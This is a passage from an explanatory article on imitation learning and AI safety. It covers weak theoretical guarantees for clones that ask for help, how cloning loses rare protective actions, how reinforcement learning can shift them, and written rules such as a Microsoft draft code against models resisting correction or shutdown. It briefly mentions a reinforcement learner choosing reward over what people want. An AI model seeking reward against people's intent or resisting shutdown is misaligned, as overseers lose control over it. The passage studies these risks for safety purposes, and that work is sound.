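The bound is far too weak for practical use. For a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, a 50% prior weight on the true demonstrator, and $\alpha=0.005$, the theorem limits the chance of a bad event to less than 100% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about $10^{-42{,}800}$. The result matters mainly because it proves that a guarantee is possible without restarts.

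The learner did much better in a small simulation than the bound suggests. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million candidate policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or in roughly 4% of the steps where a client needed a recommendation. No client quit. But the simulated demonstrator was one of the candidates, as the theorems require, and Cohen and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in many contexts.

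Without that assumption, agreement is less reassuring, because five networks trained on the same recordings may all lose the same protective action and agree to continue. Practical versions can still help. Cohen and colleagues describe experiments by Menda and colleagues in which a learner became more robust by handing control back when a group of clones disagreed enough. In work by Hoque and colleagues, once a learner started asking, it continued until its estimated error fell below a second, lower threshold. It asked more questions in total but interrupted people on fewer separate occasions.

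### Losing reckless actions too

Collapse also removes rare reckless actions, which is one reason a clone that takes the most common action can outperform the average person. But this benefit is smallest when the demonstrators are careful, because they rarely act recklessly.

Suppose a careful person takes 100 protective actions and one reckless action in 100,000 steps. If a clone takes both kinds a tenth as often, it avoids 0.9 reckless actions on average but omits 90 protective ones. This reduces total harm only if a reckless action does more than 100 times as much harm as a missing protective one. It could easily reduce harm for a clone of careless people, but these plans rely on imitating careful ones.

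### Rewards and written rules

Frontier language models now learn much of their behavior through reinforcement learning, so a collapse during imitation may not last. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 10$, only about 0.23 when $\beta=0.1$, raises the odds of an action tenfold. But if the protective action lowers the reward by the same amount, perhaps because it causes a delay, its already low odds fall tenfold.

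The evidence from language models is also mixed. Reinforcement learning seems to have restored some self-correction, but it made the Tulu 3 models less likely to respond that a question had no answer. Using it also weakens the original reason for trusting imitation, because Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only imitation learners. They point out that a reinforcement learner may have an accurate model of what people want and still choose whatever earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore remedy collapse, but a developer who relies on it needs a separate argument for safety.

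Developers can also write protective actions down as rules. In *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), Microsoft AI opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the draft forbids models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people. Any AI agents a model delegates work to must also honor shutdown instructions. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after the six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027.

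A written rule is well suited to teaching a model to accept shutdown. People can't be switched off, so recordings of them contain no direct examples of this behavior. The trigger is an explicit instruction, and the right response is nearly always the same, so the model doesn't need to match how often people respond in a particular way.

A rule such as "stop if something looks wrong" is much harder to follow, because the model has to recognize when it applies. Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model detects 90% of those steps but raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. Only about one stop in 12 would be necessary, and people might ignore the warnings or turn the rule off.

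The rule also has to affect what the system does. Software outside the model can enforce a shutdown by ending the program, regardless of what the model has learned. If developers instead teach the rule through example responses, they are using behavioral cloning again, but they can now choose how often the protective action appears in the data.

Rules can also conflict with other kinds of care. Gibson reports that Microsoft's draft requires models to stay strictly within the bounds operators request and not to expand their goals on their own. That is a sensible limit on an agent's power, but it could discourage a model from making checks that a careful person would make without being asked.
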